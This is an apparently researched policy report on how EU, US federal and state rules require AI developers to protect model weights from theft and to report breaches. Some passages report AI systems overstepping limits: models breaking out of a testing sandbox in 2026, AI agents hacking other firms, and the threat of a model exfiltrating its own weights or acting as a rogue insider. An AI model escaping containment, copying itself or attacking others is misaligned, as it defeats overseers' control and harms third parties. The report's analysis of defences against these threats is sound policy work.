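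Whether the exemption applies can also change as new open models are released. If a developer's best model is slightly ahead of every open model today, a stronger open release next month could free the developer from the commitment. This makes sense if the concern is misuse, but less sense if it is espionage, because a thief might still learn useful design secrets from a model that is no longer the best.

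A company must protect the weights of a non-exempt model until they are available for public download or it has securely deleted them. A company that withdraws a model from sale but keeps a copy on a backup drive must still protect it. The Code clearly covers models that customers use online, while California's law leaves it uncertain whether such models count as "unreleased". The Code doesn't specify who must make the weights public, so the duty would apparently also end if a thief posted them on the open internet.

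### What the security measures block

The table describes the main measures in Appendix 4 that protect weights.

| Measure | How it works | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of copies | The company records every device and location that stores the weights | Theft of a forgotten or poorly guarded copy |
| Copying alerts | The system raises an alarm if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage | An employee or intruder taking the weights away on another machine |
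| Encryption in storage and transit | The weights are unreadable without a key, which a dedicated security chip holds | Use of stolen disks or intercepted transfers |
| Confidential computing | The processor runs the model in a sealed area that other software on the machine can't read | An intruder or data-centre administrator reading the weights while the model is running |
| Restricted premises | Only necessary staff may enter, and the company checks for unauthorised people and devices | Break-ins and planted equipment |
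| Limits on interface access | Only approved people and programs can reach the weights, and the company reviews the list at least every six months | Misuse of hijacked accounts or of access that staff no longer need |
| Output rate limits | The interface restricts how fast data can leave | Copying the whole model quickly |
| Background checks | The company vets employees and contractors who could read or change the weights | Spies applying for jobs |
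| Sandboxes | The model runs in an environment isolated from other systems | A model copying itself out |
| Intrusion detection | Software watches networks and devices, and a security team responds | Attacks that have got past the other defences |

Encryption can protect the weights in storage and transfer, but a computer must decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect them while they are decrypted. The Code also requires companies to decrypt weights only into memory that doesn't keep its contents after the computer shuts down. But it requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a company could argue that the technique isn't yet practical for its largest models.

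Output limits work because models are large. If an interface released no more than one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model through it would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't apply to the answers that paying customers receive, so it wouldn't stop distillation.

Background checks may catch a job applicant with a false history, but they are less useful against an honest employee who is later bribed or threatened. The Code also calls for training staff to spot insider threats and periodically testing their integrity. It also calls for limiting how many people can access the weights without going through a hardened interface, which probably helps more because it leaves fewer employees with access they could sell.

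The Code treats a model that copies its own weights as an insider, and this is where its security rules most clearly reflect the loss-of-control argument. The defence it lists is a sandbox, but OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment in 2026, so a company can't assume that a sandbox will hold. The limits on copying and on output speed would still make it harder for an escaped model to take its own weights. Companies must also check training data for tampering, which guards against sabotage rather than theft.

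The appendix is weaker on checking whether these measures work. It calls for frequent red-teaming, in which testers try to break in, and for rewards for members of the public who find flaws. But it calls for independent outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A large developer can easily claim that its own experts are adequate, and those experts may miss the same flaws as the people who built the defences.

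Most of these measures resemble what RAND recommended for SL2 and SL3. The appendix doesn't call for isolated storage or for hardware limits on how fast data can leave, both of which RAND included at SL4. A developer that followed only the list could probably defend against a criminal gang but not an intelligence service. If the developer's Security Goal covers attacks by states, Measure 6.2 requires it to do more but doesn't specify what.

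### What developers must report

A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the security part must contain:

- the Security Goal
- all the security measures in place
- an explanation of how they meet the goal
- a justification for any substitute measures

The explanation must cover how far the measures follow international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". Companies don't have to reach any of RAND's security levels, but the reference encourages them to describe their defences on RAND's scale, which would let regulators compare developers. It would also be easy to see the mismatch if a company claimed to stop state attackers while its measures matched SL2.

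The company must also attach any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and describe the new protections it plans for models over the next six months. It must update its own report when its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must usually send a new version at least every six months.

The AI Office sees far more than the California authorities do, because it receives the report without redactions except where national security law requires them. That exception might matter for an American developer whose defences draw on classified information. The public sees at most a summary, with sensitive details removed. This lets somebody outside the company check the security details while avoiding much of the trade groups' objection to SB 53, that publishing such details helps attackers.

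The AI Office will also become a target, because it will hold detailed descriptions of how most leading developers protect their weights. Anyone who stole those descriptions would know which defences to expect. The Act requires officials to keep the information confidential, but this legal duty does not provide technical protection against theft.

The timing of the report leaves a gap, because a thief can take a model months before it goes on sale, while the AI Office needn't receive the full security case for that model until launch. The office may know the company's general plans during training, because signatories must separately submit a safety and security framework that outlines the protections they will need as models become more dangerous.

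### The five-day deadline

Measure 9.3 requires a company to file a first report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The report must cover what happened, any harm, which model was involved and how the company is responding. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

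The glossary defines exfiltration broadly, to include both access to and transfer of weights "or associated assets", whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. If a developer discovered that an intelligence service had secretly copied its model to study it, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days, even if nobody had been hurt. California's law and New York's amended law would not require the developer to report the same theft as a critical safety incident.

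The deadline applies to "serious incidents", which Article 3 of the AI Act defines by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code says that the Act's definitions take precedence over its own, so a company might argue that a theft with no such results isn't a serious incident. Signatories probably still have to report it, because the Code specifically lists exfiltration and gives it a deadline separate from those for deaths and injuries. A company that hasn't signed the Code would have a stronger argument for not reporting.

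A duty to report silent theft fits both main arguments. But these reports go to a European regulator, and the Code doesn't require an American company to tell the US agencies best placed to investigate a foreign spy.

### Enforcement

The Commission can demand information, test models, require a company to fix a problem, and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

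Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company infringed the Act intentionally or through negligence. A theft alone doesn't prove an infringement, so a company whose adequate defences failed against an exceptional attacker should escape a fine. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code, so missing a Security Goal isn't automatically an infringement either. The Commission would have to show that the company's security was inadequate, though the missed goal would be useful evidence. When it sets the amount of a fine, the Commission must also take into account commitments made under the Code.

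New procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request access to the weights of a model it is evaluating and to the infrastructure that hosts them. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening proceedings that might lead to a fine.

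These rules create a security problem. The Commission may tell a company to switch off logs of what the Commission's evaluators do, so that the company can't interfere with the test. But those logs also help the company notice intruders, and without them, someone who hijacked an evaluator's account might be harder to detect. The rules require the Commission's outside experts to maintain appropriate security but don't set a standard for it.

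The AI Office may also lack the staff to examine every developer's defences closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who led drafting of the security chapter had called for much more hiring and for better pay to attract technical specialists.

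The office has nonetheless begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered its response to that year's incidents at AI companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Those incidents were attacks by models, not thefts of model weights, but the Code sets the same five-day deadline for both.

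## The European Union: how the drafters chose which attackers to defend against

The Code of Practice lets each company decide whether to defend its models against foreign states. The first draft, in November 2024, set no minimum level of security. The second encouraged companies to prepare for theft by foreign states if they expected it, and the third required them to. The final text of July 2025 dropped that requirement. The drafters explained many of their earlier changes but not this one. They probably dropped the requirement mainly because nobody yet knew how to meet it, and because they were removing outside security standards from the text generally. The published drafts contain no sign that fear of Chinese spying shaped the result.

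### From no named attacker to a required level

The Code's drafters worked in four groups. The group responsible for technical protections, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began work in October 2024 and had only weeks to produce a first text. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) put safety and security in a single measure. It would have required companies to describe how they protected unreleased weights and any other unreleased information needed to train or use the model, with stronger protection for riskier models. The measure specified no outside attacker and included screening for insiders only as one possible step. The drafters asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply at each level of risk.

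Elsewhere in the same draft, the drafters had already named states as possible drivers of systemic risk, along with groups, individuals and autonomous AI agents. They also listed model theft as a source of risk but didn't say who might commit it.

In December, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave security its own commitment. Companies would defend against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats", in line with RAND's SL3. If companies expected state-level attackers, the draft encouraged but didn't require them to aim for SL4 or above. The drafters explained that they had specified a level they believed was appropriate because respondents had asked for more concrete protections. They didn't say why they believed it was appropriate, and they expected comments on the choice.

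The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, made SL3 an explicit minimum and turned the encouragement to defend against states into a duty. If a company could "reasonably foresee" threats from RAND's fourth class of attacker, which covers standard operations by leading state agencies, it had to research and implement protections at SL4 or an equivalent level. This would probably have made SL4 compulsory in practice for the companies with the most valuable models.

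The drafters published notes on what they had changed since December. Respondents had found the security measures too prescriptive, so companies now had to reach SL3 but could choose how. The drafters also counted AI models among the possible insiders, and let companies concentrate their protection on the riskiest versions of a model. They gave no reason for the new duty concerning state-level attackers, although it was probably the most demanding change.

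The third draft used "security goal" to mean RAND's levels. The final text, which vice-chair Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, took those levels out of the commitment. Under the final text, each company writes its own Security Goal.

| Version | Attackers named | Minimum level | Assets covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None outside the company; insiders as an example | None; protection in proportion to risk | Unreleased weights and information needed to train or use the model |
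| Second draft, December 2024 | Well-resourced non-state actors and insiders; state-level adversaries if expected | SL3; SL4 or above encouraged against states | Unreleased weights and associated assets, such as algorithmic insights |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Well-resourced "non-state-level adversaries"; human and AI insiders; state-level attackers if foreseen | SL3; SL4 required against state-level attackers | Unreleased weights and anything critical to training, including algorithmic insights, data and code |
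| Final text, July 2025 | Non-state outsiders, insiders (including models) and "other expected threat actors" | No RAND level; the company's own goal, which must cover roughly the attackers at SL3 | The model and its physical infrastructure, with detailed measures for unreleased weights |

The third draft described outside attackers as "non-state-level", which refers to an attacker's resources, so the SL3 minimum would have covered a foreign agency's low-budget operation. The final text went back to "non-state", which refers to who the attacker is. This probably matters little in practice, because defences that stop ten skilled criminals should also stop ten equally skilled spies with the same budget.

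The removal of protection for training secrets matters more. The third draft required a company to protect its algorithmic insights and training code as well as its weights, but the final measures concentrate on the weights. The phrase "associated assets" remains only in the definition of exfiltration, apparently as a leftover, so a company may have to report the theft of secrets that the detailed measures don't require it to protect.

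Other late changes eased the burden on companies. In December the drafters wanted frequent security reviews by an accredited outsider. By March such reviews were only an example of what a company might do, and the final text calls for them only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. The final text also added the exemption for models weaker than one already free to download. One change made the rules stricter. The third draft ended the duty to protect a model once the company decided to release the weights, while the final text keeps it in force until the weights are public.

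In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given a month after the Code was published, Campos (2025) said the final text still required what is "essentially security level three". Campos founded SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. He was roughly right about the attackers, but he overstated the requirement by saying that companies must be able to stop *all* non-state actors. They would have to defend against a criminal group with much more than the glossary's €1 million only if they expected one.

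### What respondents asked for

The European Commission's third draft lists 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. According to Campos, the drafters also held more than ten workshops with AI companies, and RAND and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took part too. The second and third drafts borrowed RAND's scale, but RAND had not recommended a particular level, so the drafters chose SL3 on their own judgement.

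An industry response to the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, appears in the German parliament's lobby register. It sets out a long list of objections:

- outside testing of models should be optional
- companies should have to report only confirmed incidents, not near misses
- the Code shouldn't prescribe qualifications, such as a PhD, for the staff who evaluate models
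- manipulation shouldn't be one of the risks that every company must assess

The response asks the drafters to simplify the security commitment and merge it with others that overlap. It doesn't object to SL3, to the duty to reach SL4 or to the choice of attackers. This is only one response among hundreds, and companies may have raised the matter in workshops, but it is some evidence against the idea that the whole industry campaigned to remove state-level attackers. The general complaint about "overly complex, inflexible" provisions fits the final edit better, because the commitment went from eight measures in March to two by July, with the details in an appendix.

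Some commentators had the opposite worry. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* called the third draft's requests sensible but criticized it for putting off the hardest questions. The word "appropriate" appeared 107 times in the safety and security section, and the magazine asked who would decide what it meant. The commitment on weights was one of the few places where the drafters had answered that question, by setting a security level. In the final text, they replaced that level with a duty to implement "appropriate security mitigations".

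In the recitals to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that "appropriate" measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A regulator could use this against a company that chose cheap defences. It would do less to protect against state-level attackers, because even state-of-the-art defences may not stop them.

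Developers of open models had their own reason to dislike the SL3 minimum, since they would have had to protect a model against organised crime throughout training and then release it publicly. The new exemption removes this requirement for any model weaker than one already available, though the drafters didn't say who had asked for the change.

### Why the final text stops short of states

The best-documented explanation is that state-level protection wasn't yet feasible. The third draft gave an example of how a company might set a limit on its models' hacking abilities. In the example, the company would need SL4 security before a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. The drafters added that such protections "do not yet exist and are the subject of active research". They offered the example only to show a format and said that it didn't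 imply endorsement of the content. But the same draft also contained a duty to implement SL4, so a company that foresaw state attackers would have had to install defences that, by the drafters' own account, did not yet exist.

The drafters were similarly cautious about confidential computing, which protects weights while a model is running. They asked for it "once available and practical" in December, "if feasible" in March and "as appropriate" in July.

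The difficulty of compliance explains less of the drafters' choice. Campos pointed out that security against insiders is much harder than security against outsiders, because any employee might be compromised. He said that Anthropic had removed insiders from its own comparable standard ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk, but Campos suspected that the work had also proved harder than expected. This was in May 2025, while the drafters were finishing the Code, yet they kept insiders in the minimum. If they had simply been removing whatever companies found difficult, insiders would have been an obvious choice to remove. However, the Code is voluntary, so the drafters needed the main developers to sign it, and a duty that no company could meet would have given all of them a reason to refuse.

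Proportionality is another possible reason. The drafters' principles required every measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. This is a good reason not to impose SL4 on every model above the EU's computing threshold, since no intelligence service would try to steal many of them. It also explains why the final text lets companies strengthen security in stages. But the same principles called for stricter measures where the risk was higher, which supports protecting the most dangerous models against state-level attackers. The duty in the third draft already applied only to companies that foresaw such attackers, so proportionality doesn't explain very well why the drafters dropped it.

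The Act's focus on systemic risk explains even less. The drafters based the second and third drafts on the same article of the Act as the final text, and both drafts provided for state-level attackers, so they evidently thought the law allowed them to cover such attackers. A foreign state could also use a stolen model to create a systemic risk in Europe, for instance by attacking power grids. The legal basis does explain why no version of the commitment treats the loss of a commercial or military lead as the harm to prevent.

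The drafters may also have become reluctant to mention states. In December they wrote of "state-level adversaries", in March the security duty used RAND's code for them, "OC4", and in July they wrote only of "other expected threat actors". Governments could have asked for this change, since the European Commission offered workshops to representatives of the member states and the EU treaties leave national security to those states. But there is no evidence that any government objected to the earlier wording, and a phrase like "state-level adversaries" accuses no particular country. The final text also refers to "non-state" threats, which clearly implies that there are state threats too.

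The drafters more likely removed RAND's levels to keep the text "future-proof", a goal they had held from the beginning. A scale that one institute published in 2024 might soon have dated it. They removed other outside standards from the security measures too. The third draft had tied those measures to ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard, and to several publications of NIST, the American standards agency, but the final list of measures cites neither. RAND's report remains only as an example of guidance against which companies can compare their security.

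The removal of outside standards would explain why the label SL3 disappeared while the glossary kept a description of its outside attackers. It doesn't fully explain why the glossary left out state-level attackers, because the drafters could have described those too. They would then have had to say how much protection was enough, and RAND's experts had disagreed about that. Together, feasibility and the removal of outside standards explain the result fairly well, though this is an inference.

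### Whether Chinese espionage played a part

No version of the security commitment mentions China. If concern about China influenced any version, it was most likely the third draft, because that draft required protection against state-level attackers and covered training secrets, which are mainly useful to rival developers. It also appeared in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm about Chinese competition.

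The timing is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's influence than it seems. Written comments on the second draft were due by 15 January, five days before DeepSeek released R1, so most of that feedback can't have been a reaction to it. The news or later workshops could still have influenced the drafters. But they had covered training secrets since November, and the Act's recital on cybersecurity lists algorithms and data sets as things to secure, so they could have included them without thinking about China. DeepSeek was also mainly accused of distillation, which SL4 security would not have prevented.

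The first draft mentioned "economic security" among the further risks that companies might consider. The term is missing from the third draft's list but appears again in the final text. The drafters didn't connect it to the theft of models.

Concern about loss of control influenced the text much more clearly. The second draft's measures against insiders, such as background checks, applied only to people. In the third draft, the drafters added AI models as possible insiders, explaining that they wanted to account for "rogue internal deployment", meaning a model that acts against the company while the company is using it in-house. They kept this attacker in the final text, and it is the only one whose inclusion they specifically explained at any stage of the drafting.

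Concern about misuse explains most of the rest. In the first two drafts, the drafters described the danger as the systemic risk from *possession* of the weights, so they were concerned with what a holder might do with them. The final commitment also covers "unauthorised releases", which a spy agency would want to avoid because publishing a stolen model would give it to everyone else.

For someone worried about misuse, SL3 is a sensible minimum. It is meant to stop terrorists, while SL4 mainly adds protection against states, which have less reason to want mass deaths. But states regularly carry out cyberattacks, which may be why the drafters' only example of a model that needed SL4 was one that could automate such attacks.

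## United States federal rules and the argument from Chinese theft

Concern about foreign theft appears more clearly in federal law than in the laws of California, New York or the EU, but it has led to few duties for AI developers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export control meant partly to keep advanced models out of China, then stopped enforcing it before anyone had to comply. In December 2025 Congress told the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on preventing theft by foreign states, but developers don't have to follow it. The federal bill that would do most to expose thefts that would otherwise stay hidden copies much of California's law but drops its condition that the theft cause injury.

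President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the first federal rule to require reports on weight security. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government who held the weights and how they were protected, but the order did not require any particular level of protection. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, five days after the Commerce Department published its export control.

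### Which weights needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, gave model weights their own entry, 4E091, on its list of controlled technology. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, applied the entry to closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including later fine-tuning. The Bureau excluded smaller models because developers already stored them around the world and foreign companies offered similar ones.

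Sending covered weights anywhere abroad required a licence in principle. The exceptions depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters.

| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A company headquartered in the US or one of 18 allied places, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No licence, if the storage site met security conditions and was outside Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes |
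| A company headquartered anywhere else | Licence needed, with a presumption that Commerce would refuse |
| Anyone in China, Macau or another embargoed country | Licence needed, with a presumption that Commerce would refuse |

The control also applied to models trained abroad, in Paris for example, if the developer had used advanced chips subject to American export rules.

The Bureau exempted open models because it knew of none trained with as many as 10^26 operations and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, since small companies and independent safety researchers relied on open models. A company could add at least 2 × 10^25 operations of its own training to an open model before the result could need a licence.

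A second exemption covered closed models whose developers had used less computing power than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would divert a closed model when a better one was free. The EU's Code of Practice contains a similar exemption.

Chinese developers could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing better models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3, which had topped a leaderboard for one kind of programming. If Commerce had been enforcing the rule, a release like that might have freed some American models from it.

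The control had two large gaps as a defence against Chinese theft. It added no limits on using a model online, so it did nothing to stop distillation. It also waived the usual licence for showing weights to a foreign citizen who had a permanent job with an American or allied company. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could therefore work with the weights without a licence under this control.

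### What security the overseas sites needed

The security conditions were more specific than anything in the state laws. A company storing covered weights abroad without a licence had to use a site with:

- dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data
- a limit, on every interface, on how fast data could leave
- a narrow, carefully reviewed interface wherever that limit would let someone copy the weights within six months
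- yearly certification by an outside assessor, available to Commerce
- no windows in the server rooms, and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- vetting for everyone with access to the data centre

The six-month test ties the speed limit to the size of the model. Copying a two-terabyte model at about 130 kilobytes a second would take six months, so any faster connection needed the stricter interface.

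The vetting rules were aimed at foreign intelligence services. Sites had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of China or another embargoed country. People who had worked for companies headquartered in those countries needed extra checks on their continuing ties. Sites also had to treat both the weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as highly confidential.

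These conditions would have applied from January 2026, and only to copies sent abroad. The weights control set no security standard for models kept in the United States, where American developers presumably keep most of their copies. For example, the condition that would have barred a former Chinese soldier from walking unescorted through a data centre in Madrid would not have applied in San Francisco.

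There is still a case for such a rule, because every additional copy of the weights gives thieves another place to attack, and foreign sites may be easier for a hostile government to reach. But the rule could reduce the risk of theft only at those extra sites, so it is much weaker evidence that Commerce had a plan to stop Chinese theft from American laboratories.

### The reasons Commerce gave

The Bureau's explanation combined fear of China with fear of misuse by anyone. The table separates the dangers it described.

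| Danger | Who would cause it | Argument it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Better weapons, military planning and intelligence work | Foreign governments, especially China's | Chinese theft |
| Mass surveillance and other human rights abuses | Foreign governments, especially China's | Chinese theft, though the harm is repression and not a lost lead |
| Chemical or biological weapons designed by non-experts | States and non-state groups | Catastrophic misuse |
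| Powerful cyberattacks | "Malicious actors" in general | Catastrophic misuse, by states or others |
| Permanent possession of a leading model | A terrorist organisation | Catastrophic misuse |

The last danger matters most for the weights control. To explain why it would refuse licences by default, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a terrorist group, rather than the Chinese army, obtaining a model's weights. It added that after even one diversion, further spread would be difficult to stop. It also wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the weights spread around the world, which fits the misuse argument.

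China was more prominent in the case for controlling chips. The Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and argued that the danger was greater for weights because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. But buying through a subsidiary is diversion, in which a seemingly lawful buyer passes goods to a forbidden one. It shows that Chinese companies would evade export controls, but not that China's government would break into an American developer.

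The Bureau cited the American lead in AI mainly as a reason to permit exports. It wrote that American companies might need to build data centres and store models abroad to stay ahead. The usual argument about Chinese theft is that a thief could take that lead, but the Bureau developed this idea much less than it did the military danger.

The rule's wording fit both purposes. The list of countries, the vetting of former foreign officials and the protection of training techniques all fit a fear of Chinese acquisition. The exemption for models that open models had already matched fits either fear, since terrorists and foreign armies can both use an openly available model. No part of the weights control concerned a model escaping on its own.

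It is harder to say which purpose persuaded the officials who approved the rule. Export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public first, so the Bureau put this one into effect before inviting comments. There is therefore no public draft to compare with the published rule, and no record of bargaining over the weights control.

The Bureau said that a hostile country couldn't train its own advanced weights without thousands of advanced chips. If so, the better the chip controls work, the more a Chinese laboratory gains by stealing a finished model. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. A shortage that severe strengthens the motive for theft, but it also limits how widely the thief could run the stolen model.

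### Why Commerce dropped the control

The new administration objected to the rule mostly for reasons unrelated to weights. In May 2025, Commerce said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On diplomacy, it complained that the rule insulted dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, which analyses trade and sanctions risks.

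These complaints are about licensing and how the rule ranked countries, and someone could accept them all and still think that China might steal a model. Commerce gave up the control on weights but kept its worry about China as a reason to control chips. With the announcement, it issued three pieces of guidance, on chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips and the use of Chinese chips, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Kharon read the guidance as aiming more narrowly at China's access to the technology.

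Commerce planned to rescind portions of the rule and replace them with a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

GAO found in May 2026 that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, which could then have voted to disapprove it. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The disagreement mattered in practice because, until the formal repeal late in 2026, a change of policy could have revived the weights control without new legislation or a new regulation. The chip regulation that apparently carried out the repeal does not replace the weights control.

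### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Commerce used export controls against an American developer even while the weights rule was dormant. On 12 June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The article treats this action, together with a nominally voluntary scheme for government access to models before release, as a licensing system in practice.

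Two months later, Cheung and Wang claimed that Washington had no legal tool for controlling model weights. They were discussing published weights, and were largely right about those because the Diffusion Rule had exempted them. For closed models, however, the June action showed that Commerce could quickly restrict a named developer without enforcing the rule.

But withdrawing a model from customers does not secure its weights. A withdrawal can prevent misuse through the developer's own service and interrupt distillation. The weights stay on the developer's servers, where they are as easy to steal as before. If the government's main worry had been theft, it would have had more reason to inspect those servers than to close the service.

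### What the defence act requires

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections concern AI security.

| Section | What Congress ordered | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A policy on the security of the Defense Department's AI systems | The department |
| 1513 | A security framework for AI that the department acquires | The department, then its contractors |
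| 6601 | Guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states | The NSA |

Section 1512 mostly governs the department's internal practices. It gave the department 180 days to write the policy and until 31 August 2026 to report on threats and defences, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists the threats the policy must address, including tampering with models, data leaks and inputs designed to make a model misbehave.

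Section 1513 comes closer to requiring developers to protect weights. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* explains that the department must write its framework into its procurement rules and its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. Developers will then have to meet the standards to sell AI to the department. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the standards must cover theft, insider threats and tampering, but the department must also weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit.

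The framework is meant to reduce risks to the department from the AI it buys. It could require a contractor to guard the copy of a model that soldiers use but not the company's unreleased research models, which a Chinese laboratory might want more. A developer with no defence business could ignore the framework.

The Chinese-theft argument is clearest in section 6601. It tells the NSA's director to develop "security guidance to defend artificial intelligence technologies from technology theft by nation-state adversaries", as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The guidance must:

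- identify weaknesses that foreign states could use to steal or sabotage advanced AI
- identify what in the supply chain or the development process would help those states make progress if they got hold of it
- describe how to prevent, detect and recover from their attacks

Unlike either state law, the second item treats a rival's progress as a harm in itself, even if nobody builds a weapon or gets hurt. The section doesn't name China, and "nation-state adversaries" also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. But of these four countries, China has the AI developers who could make the most of a stolen American model.

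The section binds only the NSA. Companies may help write the guidance but are not required to follow it. Congress set no deadline, and the NSA may issue the guidance in classified or unclassified form. A classified version could include details of real foreign operations, but a developer would need staff with security clearances to read it.

Voluntary guidance could give companies information that only governments have about foreign spies. It does much less to address underinvestment in security, since a developer that finds the NSA's advice too expensive to follow can decline it.

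### The playbook that became guidance

Section 6601 doesn't contain the word "playbook", though some people describe it as creating an "AI Security Playbook". The word comes from a separate bill, H.R. 3919, which Representative Darin LaHood introduced in June 2025 and which would also have given the task to the NSA. Section 6601 probably grew out of that bill, given their overlap, but it is shorter and requires less.

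The bill concerned AI with "critical capabilities", such as the ability to match human experts in biological weapons, hacking or AI research, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 3919*. According to the summary on congress.wiki (2025), it covered theft by foreign "or other well‑resourced actors" and gave model weights as an example of what would be most harmful to lose. Under the bill, the NSA would also consider when the government might need to be heavily involved, including a hypothetical plan for highly secure, government-run AI systems.

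The enacted section omits that plan and the word "weights", but it still covers weights in substance, because they are the obvious example of something that would speed up a rival's progress. It is more revealing that the section covers only attacks by states, while the bill would have covered a rich criminal group.

That change moved the text towards the Chinese-theft argument and away from the misuse argument, but it doesn't prove that members of Congress voted for it out of fear of China. The NSA mainly works against foreign powers, so someone may have narrowed the task to fit the agency. The request for voluntary guidance was also only a few lines in a defence law with thousands of other provisions, so it is unlikely to have changed many votes.

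### Whether the argument changed with the audience

Federal texts refer to foreign states and state laws refer to catastrophes, perhaps because the two levels of government have different powers. Congress and the Commerce Department have powers over defence, intelligence and exports, and must justify using them in those terms. California can't run a counter-intelligence service, but it does regulate dangerous products. The difference needn't mean that advocates tell each audience what it wants to hear, since someone who sincerely holds both fears would have good reason to raise a different one in each place.

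Showing that an organisation changed its argument would require comparing what it told both audiences about the same measure at about the same time. Anthropic's statements don't allow that comparison because they concern different problems and come from different years. Its 2025 letter endorsing SB 53 in Sacramento concerned safety disclosure and didn't mention foreign copying. Its accusations against Chinese companies, which Toner relayed to senators in April 2026, concerned distillation. The company could have made both statements to either audience.

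Toner's testimony is evidence against a neat division, because it put the misuse argument to a Senate committee alongside the warnings about theft.

Advocacy in Washington also did not always rely on rivalry with China. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* presented section 1513 as a way to reduce risks to the Defense Department, and listed the theft of systems and data alongside tampering and supply-chain problems. This argument rests on the department's need, as a buyer, for secure products, and would be equally strong if China had no AI industry.

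Opponents of the state laws, such as the business coalition in Sacramento and the super PAC that campaigned against Bores, cited foreign rivals as a reason for fewer duties, while in section 6601 theft by foreign states is a reason for better security. The same fear can therefore support opposite policies, so a lobbyist who voices it may or may not want weights protected.

### Bills that would make silent theft reportable

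In 2026, members of Congress began to propose rules that the state laws had left out. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as drafted for introduction by Representative Obernolte in July, copies California's list of critical safety incidents almost word for word. But it counts any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody dies or is injured. A developer would have 72 hours to report a theft after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred.

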